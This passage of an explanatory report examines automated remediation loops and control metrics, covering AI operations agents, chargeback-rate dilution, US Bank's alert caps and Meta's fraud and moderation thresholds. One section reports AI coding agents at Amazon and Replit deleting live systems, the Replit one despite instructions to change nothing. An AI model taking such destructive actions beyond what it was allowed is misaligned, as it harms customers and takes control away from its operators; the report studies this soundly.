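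The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts. If traffic rises during a good repair, severity may rise too, and the software will then undo the repair. This might help explain a result in SREGym. Brief, unrelated disturbances cut the repair rate of STRATUS from 79% to 61%, while a general coding agent with the same language model stayed at about 76%.

The undo rule is only as reliable as the severity figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS solved eight ITBench problems merely by restarting programs. In the AWS outage, failed checks on healthy machines would also have raised the severity figure. At the bank, late fraud labels would delay the comparison.

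### Agents that damaged live systems

The best-known dispute about an AI agent in a live system also concerns Amazon. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer.

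An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that there was an interruption in December. Amazon attributes it to "user error", specifically misconfigured access permissions. It says that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, the company has since added numerous safeguards. Amazon sells these tools, so it has a commercial reason to play down the agent's role. Its account and the Financial Times's conflict less than they seem to, since overly broad permissions can allow an agent to carry out a bad decision. Engineers gave the agent the task, and neither account shows that an alarm started the work.

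Two other cases resemble a remediation loop even less. *Who Operates the Operators?*, a newsletter post by mohamedkadri, describes how an AI agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. In 2026, another agent did similar damage at a small company called PocketOS. These cases matter for any automatic repair because they show that an agent with enough access can ignore an instruction. But the post does not indicate that either agent was responding to a monitor, and it is a weak source for the details.

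### Why the reports give no failure rate

The same post mentions that a software vendor counted 73 incidents caused by agents between January and May 2026. Without the number of tasks that agents completed in those months, readers can't tell from this count whether agents are dangerous. If one company's software makes four bad repairs in four million and another's makes four in forty, both may publish four reports, but the second fails 100,000 times as often. AWS's DNS software updates hundreds of thousands of records and must have worked correctly many times before October 2025, but incident reports leave out successful updates.

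Reports also overrepresent some side effects. Oscillation and overload can take a service down, which customers notice and operators have to explain. Masking and metric gaming keep the metric on target and may never cause an incident, so the low number of public reports about them is weak evidence that they are rare. At Cloudflare, the false bot scores came to light alongside an obvious crash.

Success stories have the opposite bias. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review, lists several companies that use AI agents in live operations. One agent assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by about a quarter. Another had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors. In every case, the company that built the agent reported the results, and no one has independently replicated them.

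Operators' actions after an outage give some indication of how much they value the automation. AWS turned automatic failover back on the same afternoon, before it had built the new limit on removing capacity, which suggests it considered the region safer with failover. It turned off the DNS software worldwide until it could fix the conflict between enactors. Facebook also left its configuration checker off while it looked for a design that could handle feedback.

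## Fraud controls in court records, regulators' files and company documents

Documents that companies didn't choose to publish are better evidence of metric gaming and masking than incident reports. They include court records from a lawsuit over card disputes, a bank's agreement with US prosecutors and leaked Meta documents. In each case, software did much of the counting or scoring, but people chose the limits and most of the responses.

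### Diluting a chargeback rate

A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment, or who feels cheated by a merchant, can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can send evidence that the charge was valid, but loses the money if the bank isn't convinced. Card networks such as Visa track chargebacks because a high rate often means that a merchant is cheating its customers. A merchant whose rate is above the network's limit faces extra monitoring, and sometimes penalties or the loss of its card-processing account.

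The traditional rate is the number of chargebacks divided by the number of transactions. A merchant with 150 disputes in 10,000 payments has a rate of 1.5%. If it adds 10,000 sham purchases of one cent each, the rate falls to 0.75%, although just as many customers have complained. With C chargebacks and N payments, the number of sham purchases that brings the rate down to r is

C/r − N

For this merchant to reach 0.9%, it needs about 6,670.

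In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, and the state of Florida sued Chargebacks911. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) alleges that the company sold dilution as a service from 2013 to 2019, charging small amounts, such as $1.95, to prepaid gift cards and linking each charge to a real person on the merchant's customer list. That person got an email offering a promotional credit, and the charge counted as a transaction even if they didn't claim the credit, which few people did.

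At the time, a merchant reached Visa's limit if it had at least 100 chargebacks in a month and a chargeback rate of 0.9% or more. According to the FTC, Chargebacks911 calculated how many charges each merchant needed by the end of the month. In one email, its chief executive told a client that 6,775 were needed to reach a target of 2.75%. Another client asked the company to make the charges more slowly so that they wouldn't look suspicious, and an employee agreed. More than 30 merchants used the service, which made over four million charges and earned the company more than $6 million.

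This was a remediation loop run by people, in which each correction changed only the denominator.

The emails are strong evidence of what the service was for, but the parties settled in November 2023 and no court tested the allegations. The FTC announced that the company and its owners could no longer work with certain high-risk clients or use deceptive tactics against customers' disputes. The Florida Attorney General's *AG Moody Secures $150K from Chargebacks911 Over Deceptive Tactics* adds that the order bans techniques such as the small-charge service. The $150,000 secured from the company is about 2.5% of what the service allegedly earned. In PYMNTS's *FTC Bars Chargebacks911 From Using Deceptive Practices*, the company says the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The case covers only one supplier's clients, so it can't show how many merchants dilute their rates on their own.

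### The card networks' current limits

Visa has since merged its separate programmes for fraud and disputes. Visa (2025) defines the new ratio, for payments made without presenting a card, as

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

In the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, the threshold for an excessive merchant ratio fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. A merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month, so the merchant with 150 disputes would no longer be flagged there.

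A minimum count protects small merchants from noise, since two disputes in 100 sales make 2%. It doesn't prevent dilution, because a merchant is flagged only if it exceeds both limits and can escape by lowering the ratio alone. Suppose a merchant has 1,600 fraud reports and disputes in 100,000 payments, or 1.6%. About 6,700 sham purchases would bring the ratio just below 1.5%. At the $1 to $2 that Chargebacks911 allegedly charged apiece, these would cost between $6,700 and $13,400.

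Visa's fee for a merchant above the limit is $8 per dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a support page from the payment processor Checkout.com. That comes to $12,800 for the month, so dilution might barely cover its own cost if the fee were the only penalty. A merchant that feared losing its account would have a much stronger reason to try it.

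Visa also limits the ratio that each merchant's bank can have across all its merchants. This gives the bank a reason to drop bad merchants but less reason to look for sham purchases, because they lower the bank's own ratio too.

The ratio leaves out disputes that merchants resolve through Visa's approved pre-dispute services. This lowers the ratio for merchants that refund customers quickly, but also for merchants that overcharge everyone and refund only those who complain.

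The available figure for Mastercard comes from a weaker source, a vendor's article from 2026. Beancount's *Visa and Mastercard Just Tightened Chargeback Monitoring Again* puts the start of Mastercard's programme at 100 chargebacks a month.

### The European Union's fraud-rate rule

European payment providers normally have to check a customer's identity in two independent ways, for instance with a password and a code from the customer's phone. This is called strong customer authentication. It stops some fraud, but it also makes some customers give up on a purchase. Rules from the European Union (2018) let a provider skip the check for an online payment on three conditions. The amount must be below a limit, a real-time risk analysis must find nothing abnormal, and the provider's fraud rate must be no higher than a reference rate. The fraud rate is

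value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

over a rolling period of 90 days.

This rate is calculated by value, so one-cent purchases hardly affect it. If 10,000 payments average €50, they total €500,000, and another 10,000 payments of one cent add only €100. A fraud rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.09998%. Refunds don't lower the rate either, because the provider has to count fraud even when it recovers the money. Auditors also have to review the calculation.

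The rate can still hide high fraud on exempt payments, because it combines them with authenticated payments. Suppose the reference rate is 0.1% and 80% of a provider's payments by value are authenticated, with a fraud rate of 0.05%. The other 20% are exempt, with a rate of 0.25%. The overall rate is 0.09%, so the provider keeps the exemption even though fraud on exempt payments is two and a half times the reference rate. However, providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, at least quarterly, so a supervisor who asks can see the difference.

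Under the rule, a provider must report to its supervisor as soon as its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate, but it loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above it. Suppose fraud jumps from 0.08% to 0.12% of payments. The rolling rate takes 45 days to pass the reference rate of 0.1%. If the jump comes on the first day of a quarter, the provider can keep using the exemption for 180 days. If it comes later in the quarter, the delay can be about 135 to 225 days. Late reports of fraud would lengthen the delay.

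The delay keeps a single bad month from disrupting millions of purchases and gives the provider time to fix the cause. It also lets payments stay exempt for months while the fraud rate is above the rule's limit.

The provider can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the reference rate. The rule uses the same threshold in both directions, unlike hysteresis, and only the waiting time differs, so it could produce a slow oscillation. If authenticating every payment brings fraud back to 0.08%, the exemption returns after a quarter, fraud rises again, and the provider loses the exemption two quarters later, completing a nine-month cycle. A real provider would probably tighten its risk scoring first, because it has to give its supervisor a plan for getting back below the reference rate.

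The regulation requires a risk score for every payment that might be exempt, and only software can produce one fast enough. The provider is legally required to report a breach and give up the exemption, but the regulation doesn't require either step to be automatic.

New payment laws will replace the current ones but haven't changed the rule yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after official publication, or spring 2028 at the earliest. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps the exemption for low-risk payments and asks the European Banking Authority to update the technical standards. PwC Legal expects most new standards 12 to 18 months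 after the law enters into force. The reference rates and the two-quarter wait could change then.

### Alerts capped to fit the staff at US Bank

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software usually raises an alert, and an investigator decides whether to file a report. In February 2018 US Bancorp, the parent of the country's fifth-largest bank, settled charges that it had limited the number of alerts to suit the size of its staff. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which US Bancorp agreed was accurate, describes how it did this.

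Each month, one of the bank's monitoring tools scored every transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set a fixed number of alerts per month, although it could have set a cut-off score and investigated every transaction above it. Staff cut the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew.

When software issues a fixed number of alerts, the cut-off score changes automatically with the number of high-scoring transactions. If 1,000 transactions a month score above 80 and the software flags the 500 highest, investigators see half of them. If the bank doubles in size and 2,000 transactions score above 80, the software still flags 500, and investigators see only a quarter. The number of alerts stays on target however much suspicious activity there is.

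The second tool ran 22 rules over the transactions, and the bank capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. Staff also sorted the results of several rules on wire transfers to decide which to investigate. In June 2013 these rules flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and fewer than 100 of them got an investigative review. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators.

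The bank knew what it was missing because it tested for it. From at least 2007, investigators reviewed samples of transactions that fell just below the alert limits, and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report:

| Period | Share of sampled items that led to a report |
|---|---|
| Up to October 2009 | 17 of 47, or 36% |
| Year to November 2011 | 30–80% on average, depending on the rule |

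An internal memo gave the first result as 26%, which is an arithmetic error. For the second period, FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an overall average of 50%. The small sample of 47 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but even at the bottom of that range, more than one item in five would have deserved a report.

Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to lower them, but the bank lacked the investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the limit and be reviewed then. The employee who made this argument had a small sample in which fewer than half did. The U.S. Department of Justice says in the agreed statement that the bank stopped the tests primarily because of the high rates they found, which it wasn't addressing. The tests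 had worked like the random holdouts that some online merchants use to learn about blocked payments. Without them, the bank had no regular measure of what it was missing because of the caps.

A new compliance officer later ordered an end to the scoring tool's fixed number of alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a fixed cut-off, the kind of threshold that regulators expect. They chose a level that would produce about 500 alerts a month, which kept the workload the same. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610.

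Another rule suppressed new alerts on any account that had generated one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that FinCEN describes as productive.

After the authorities stepped in, the bank re-examined six months of transactions from before it fixed each problem. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. About 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the earlier tests, probably because those tests sampled items just under the limits, where the most suspicious of the uninvestigated transactions were. A rate of 50% there doesn't mean that half of everything below the limit was suspicious.

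The caps caused only some of the late reports. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them, covering $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Others came from gaps such as money transfers by non-customers, which the software did not monitor. A report records a suspicion, and many suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

US Bancorp forfeited $528 million, and two regulators announced penalties of $75 million and $185 million against the bank, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). These sums don't measure the harm done by the caps, because the prosecutors' case also covered the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business.

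Software at US Bank scored and ranked transactions, then raised alerts up to a cap. People set the cap, ended the tests and hid both actions from the regulator. KFGO quotes FinCEN's director as saying that subordinates and regulators had warned one executive about capping alerts. No model retrained or adjusted itself, so the case is evidence of how operators mask a problem and game a control, but it is little evidence about automatic repair.

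The evidence about events at this one bank is unusually good, because the company accepted the account and staff had put their reasons in writing. The compliance officer who had requested more staff in 2009 later described the programme as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors". Prosecutors can't build the same case against a bank that never tests below its limits, because there are no test results it could be shown to have ignored. Enforcement files may therefore overrepresent organisations that measured their own failures.

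### Meta's price for suspected scams

In November and December 2025, Reuters published several articles about internal Meta documents on fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. A leaked document can prove that employees wrote a sentence or calculated a figure, but readers can't tell how typical the document was or whether managers followed it. Meta has sometimes confirmed a practice and disputed only its purpose, and those practices are the best established.

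Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. If the probabilities are accurate, about 19 of every 20 advertisers who score just below the cut-off are fraudsters, and all 20 stay. If a ban were the only option, the cut-off would mean that Meta considered one wrongful ban as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue.

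Since 2024, Meta had also charged suspected fraudsters below the cut-off more to win an ad auction, a measure that staff called "penalty bids". Suppose an ad has to beat an honest rival's bid of $6, and the penalty raises the price to $9. A scammer who expects to make $8 from the ad drops out, and the rival's ad appears. A scammer who expects to make $10 still buys it, and Meta collects $9 instead of $6. The penalty removes the less profitable scams, and Meta earns more from the rest. Stone said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. A fall in revenue suggests that many scammers did drop out.

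Software calculated the probability and applied the higher price without human approval, while people chose the cut-off and the policy. For ads from large Chinese agencies, Meta added human review, which slowed enforcement. An ad that software flagged stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims.

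Meta also tolerated more violations from some customers than from others. Staff wrote that a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.

### A limit on lost revenue

The documents describe a second limit, which worked against the first. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned advertising, so the limit was about a seventieth of that share. Stone called the projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said that the true figure was lower but didn't provide it.

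The limit was a guardrail metric that protected Meta's revenue from its own fraud controls. Revenue from honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake also counted toward it. If honest ads made up a fifth of the blocked revenue, the team could block only $108 million in revenue from scam ads before reaching the limit. With a less accurate model, the team would therefore have to leave more fraud in place.

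Stone said that the 0.15% was from a revenue projection, not a hard limit. The manager in charge had written "We have specific revenue guardrails", which suggests that staff treated it as a limit. Other documents give Stone some support, as they show that Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times as large as 0.15%. If Meta meant to reach that target, the limit can't have covered everything it did against such ads. The limit may have applied to only one team's decisions, or managers may have been willing to exceed it.

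Events in China are better evidence that enforcement depended on business decisions. A special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The timing fits Reuters's account, but scammers may also have found ways around the team's controls.

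### Cleaning up what regulators search

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, and noticed that Japanese regulators were searching the library to see how well the company dealt with scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted any ads that looked fraudulent. A later memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. According to Reuters, staff said the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

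Stone replied that Meta had removed these ads from its platforms altogether, and that fewer scams in the library means fewer scams on the platform. Reuters also reports that Meta removed the ads from the platform, so the dispute is about how representative the searches were. Suppose Japanese users could see 10,000 scam ads and regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, users could still see 9,500 scam ads, but the regulators' searches would find none. Stone's statement would be true, but the searches would badly mislead regulators about how many scams remained.

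In Japan, people chose the search terms, but Meta later automated part of the work by setting its software to repeat the enforcement checks on every ad that appeared in a new library search. A regulator's search could therefore trigger the removal of the ads it had just found, so a second search would look cleaner even if the rest of the platform hadn't changed. A random sample of ads that users had seen would be much harder to clean up in advance.

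Japan didn't require verification, and a prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. The documents don't prove that the clean-up changed the government's decision. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries, so staff evidently thought it had worked.

### Scams that moved to other countries

Taiwan required verification of all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. But many scammers target several countries at once, and when an unverified advertiser couldn't reach Taiwan, Meta's delivery software showed the ad more often elsewhere. Staff wrote that the revenue had moved to the remaining countries, and that this "would go for harm as well".

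Suppose a scam advertiser spends $90 a day, split equally between Taiwan and two other countries. If Taiwan blocks the ad and the software still spends the whole budget, each of the other two gets $45 instead of $30. A monitor in Taiwan would record complete success, even though total spending on the scam was still $90. In practice, Meta recovered much but not all of the lost revenue, so total exposure may have fallen somewhat.

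This shift was automatic, and the reporting gives no sign that anyone designed it for scams. Ordinary delivery software spends an advertiser's budget wherever it is allowed to. Once staff knew about the displacement, they concluded that only worldwide verification would prevent it. Meta considered this, at an estimated cost of $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided against it. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures. Stone also said that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

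Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger improvements than Meta found in its tests. It says investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. These figures cover only those two kinds of scam and a longer period than the tests. During that period Taiwan also fined Meta, scanned ads with its own AI system and let citizens report them, so the figures don't isolate the effect of verification. They also don't count the ads that moved abroad.

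### Whether falling complaints mean fewer scams

Meta's main evidence of progress is that users report fewer scams. In November 2025 Stone said that reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) gives his figure as well over 50% in 15 months. A decline that large is hard to dismiss, and fewer scams would produce it, but so could users giving up on reporting. In 2023 Meta's own staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but a user who got no reply after reporting a message might well not report an ad.

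Stone also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. That is enforcement on a large scale, but removals can rise because the controls have improved or because there are more scams.

Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, proposed a simpler control to Lazarus. Meta could measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and, every quarter or year, drop partners whose rate is above a threshold. If the rate were based on the number of ads, an agency could lower it by running thousands of cheap, harmless ones, just as merchants lowered their chargeback rates with small purchases. Weighting each ad by the money spent on it or the number of people who saw it would make this tactic much more expensive.

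## Content moderation in oversight decisions and platform reports

When a platform takes down a post, the user can usually appeal, and the platform learns from a successful appeal that it made a mistake. Some appeals against Meta go to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews selected decisions on Facebook and Instagram and can overrule the company. The Board's published decisions describe what software and people each did to a post, so they are a rare record of how automatic removal works inside the company.

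### A lower cut-off after 7 October

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking roughly 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta uses models called classifiers to score how likely a post is to break a rule, and software removes a post when its score passes a cut-off. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* reports that Meta lowered the cut-off for violent and graphic posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. Its companion decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, reports that Meta also lowered the cut-offs for hate speech, incitement and bullying. People made these changes, and software applied them to each post.

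Meta accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer violations. The only reported figures are for hiding comments, a milder action. 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta normally hid a comment at 80% confidence that it broke a rule, and lowered this threshold to 40% for the Middle East and 25% for the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate, about three in four comments that scored just above 25% broke no rule. By comparison, Meta banned suspected scam advertisers only at 95% confidence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Meta denied discriminating against Palestinian content.

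Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, according to a letter quoted by The Intercept (2024). That total can't show how many posts Meta removed because of the change, since it also includes items that only received warning screens, and a surge of violent posts would have raised it at any cut-off.

Meta's *Integrity Reports Q4 2023* attributes a rise in enforcement and appeals under two policies to the war, and says that prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules, stayed about the same in most areas. Prevalence doesn't count harmless posts that the software removes, so it can stay steady however many of them there are.

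### One video and its appeal

In the second week of November, a user posted an Instagram video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless on the ground. The case then went through four steps:

1. Software removed the video as violent and graphic.
2. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because classifiers gave "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.
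3. The user went to the Oversight Board, which selected the case.
4. Meta looked again, couldn't establish that the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited, and restored it with a warning screen.

Meta added that the video should have stayed up behind a warning even if organs had been visible, because the user was raising awareness. The Board noted that Meta's software did not appear to be set up to apply a warning in such cases.

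The Board thought the lower cut-off may have contributed to the video's removal. But if the classifiers really were highly confident, they might have removed it under the old cut-off too. The case is stronger evidence about the appeal, because a classifier that misjudges a video once will probably misjudge it again.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions. It criticised the lack of human oversight and objected that Meta kept the restored video out of recommendations to adults, which limited the reach of material of high public interest.

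### Removal without penalties

Removals often bring a strike against the account, and accumulated strikes lead to restrictions or suspension. During the war, Meta withheld strikes when software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to be violations. It also withheld them for some graphic content, which Meta (2024) says it did to avoid penalising people who were raising awareness of the conflict.

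Strikes can turn a moderate rate of wrongful removals into a high rate of wrongful suspensions. Suppose that five strikes suspend an account and that a user posts 20 harmless videos of the war. If software has a 10% chance of wrongly removing each video, independently of the others, the user has a 4% chance of suspension. If a lower cut-off raises the chance of removal to 30%, the chance of suspension rises to 76%.

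In the hostage case, the Board said it was reasonable for Meta to withhold strikes when it strictly applies a blanket rule. In the Al-Shifa case, the Board said withholding strikes was not enough, because people still couldn't share information about possible violations of humanitarian law.

The hostage case also shows why Meta could tighten its rules faster than it could relax them. Software can enforce a ban on known videos by itself, but human reviewers are needed for an exception that depends on why someone posted a video. At first Meta removed all videos of the kidnappings, including one that a user had posted to condemn the attack. Families and Israeli officials were soon sharing such videos to raise awareness. Around 20 October Meta began to allow them with a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" list, which get extra human review. Other users had to wait until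 16 November because Meta was unsure whether it had enough reviewers.

### No public date for the return

Meta described the lower cut-offs as temporary, but by 11 December 2023, 65 days after the attack, it had not returned them to their earlier levels. According to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, Meta said it would publish no further updates because the Board made no formal recommendations in the cases.

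By April 2024 Meta had told 7amleh and its partners that it had lifted "most" temporary measures. In an August letter to United Nations experts, Meta (2024) listed the changed cut-offs as an example of measures it tries to keep time-limited. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation finds Facebook restricting content from Palestinian news outlets* quotes a BBC report from December 2024, in which Meta said it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war but did not say when. If that statement covers the cut-offs, Meta raised them again during the year after the Board's decision. If Meta had used hysteresis and stated the level of violent content at which the measure would end, outsiders could have checked the timing.

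### How one listing removes every copy

Meta also removes posts by matching them against banks, which are lists of images and videos it has already judged. Software turns each image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and looks for the same hash in new uploads or existing posts. Meta can set a bank to delete matches, add a warning to them or leave them up.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a mistake spreads through such a bank. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta says two reviewers must agree before an item is added. In January 2022 software found the user's post, which only three people had viewed in 16 months, and removed it. The user appealed,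 but Meta kept the post down under a different rule.

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and 210 of the appeals succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger another removal. This is masking, because restoring individual posts did not fix the fault. Meta's monitoring detected the problem from the removals and successful appeals and alerted an engineering team, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case.

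Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. The total would be about 2,150 if one user in ten appealed, and about 21,500 if one in 100 did.

If software had decided the appeals by checking each copy against the bank again, every copy would still have matched and all 215 appeals would have failed. The recorded success rate would have been zero instead of 98%, and an alert based on successful appeals would never have gone off. Automatic rejection of appeals can therefore hide the worst errors, because decisions that are never overturned appear the most certain.

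Automatic closure can also hide missed violations. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure that a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board selected the case. In another Board decision, on three posts about Israel and Palestinians, users appealed the decisions to leave the posts up, and an automated tool closed their appeals.

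The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals about hate speech removals alone in February 2024. If each reviewer decided 200 appeals a day, reviewing them all would occupy about 1,200 people every day of the month. Meta could instead have people decide 1,000 randomly chosen appeals, which would estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points, even if software decided the rest. A sample of that size could easily miss a single bad bank entry, though, so Meta would also need to sample appeals for each item that causes many removals.

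The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked items with many successful appeals and set a deadline for removing mistaken entries. Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. A bank can also spread a correction as widely as an error. After restoring the Al-Shifa video, Meta added a copy to a bank so that identical videos would stay up behind a warning.

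### YouTube's removals in 2020

YouTube tried heavier automation on a larger scale in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers out of the office. It let software remove more videos without human review, and in areas such as child safety and violent extremism it knowingly accepted more mistakes. YouTube's published figures show the effect:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
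|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of appeals per removal barely changed, so a monitor that tracked only that figure would have missed the rise in mistakes. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, which was visible only because YouTube kept enough people to decide them. That share isn't an error rate for all removals, since people are more likely to appeal when they think the removal was wrong. YouTube also withheld strikes for most videos removed without human review, which protected users whose videos were wrongly removed but gave them less reason to appeal.

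In September 2020 YouTube said it was bringing back more human reviewers. People therefore decided both to increase automation and later to scale it back, with appeal results as part of the evidence.

### Meta's higher cut-off in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that, in contrast to its crisis measures, it would require much more confidence before software removed a post. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user's report before acting. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

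Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the estimated prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

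A fall in the number of mistakes doesn't prove that decisions became more accurate. If Meta removed half as many posts and was wrong equally often, mistakes would also fall by half. Violent content rose from six or seven views in 10,000 to nine, which is a small change in absolute terms but an increase of more than a quarter.

Changes to the rules make some of these comparisons harder. Meta (2026) explains that it rewrote its hate speech policy in the same month in response to concerns about excessive enforcement and to allow more free expression. Prevalence measures violations of the current rules, so when Meta permits a type of insult, posts containing it are no longer counted, even if users see just as many. UltraViolet (2025) argues in a campaign letter that harmful content increased after the changes, and quotes users who describe threats and a fear of commenting. Such accounts can reveal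 harm that Meta's definitions exclude, but not how common it is.

### Oscillation or a change of policy

Meta removed posts more readily in 2023 and less readily in 2025. This shift differs from a technical oscillation, such as the bank's cut-off moving between 90 and 92, in which the target stays the same and the loop's own corrections cause the reversals.

Meta's two changes don't fit that description. The cut-offs of October 2023 applied to content from one conflict, and Meta said it had already reversed its wartime changes before it announced the 2025 change. The 2025 change therefore started from Meta's ordinary settings rather than undoing the earlier one, and it came with other decisions, including an end to the company's fact-checking programme. Meta's safety advisory council wrote that people perceived the changes as "finalised and ideologically driven", according to MediaPost's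 *Safety Council To Meta*.

Meta's two changes in 15 months, made for different reasons, are better explained as policy than as oscillation. Feedback played a part, since Meta cited its own estimate of wrongful removals, but a company can use evidence of errors to choose a new balance between wrongful removals and missed violations. The evidence would point to oscillation if Meta lowered the cut-off again because harmful posts had increased, then raised it because mistakes had increased, and repeated the cycle with the same goals.

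### Mistaken account bans

A wrongful ban does more damage than the wrongful removal of a post because it can cut the user off from everything in the account. In 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly banned users for alleged child sexual exploitation, and that Meta reinstated accounts after reporters raised the cases with the company. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem.

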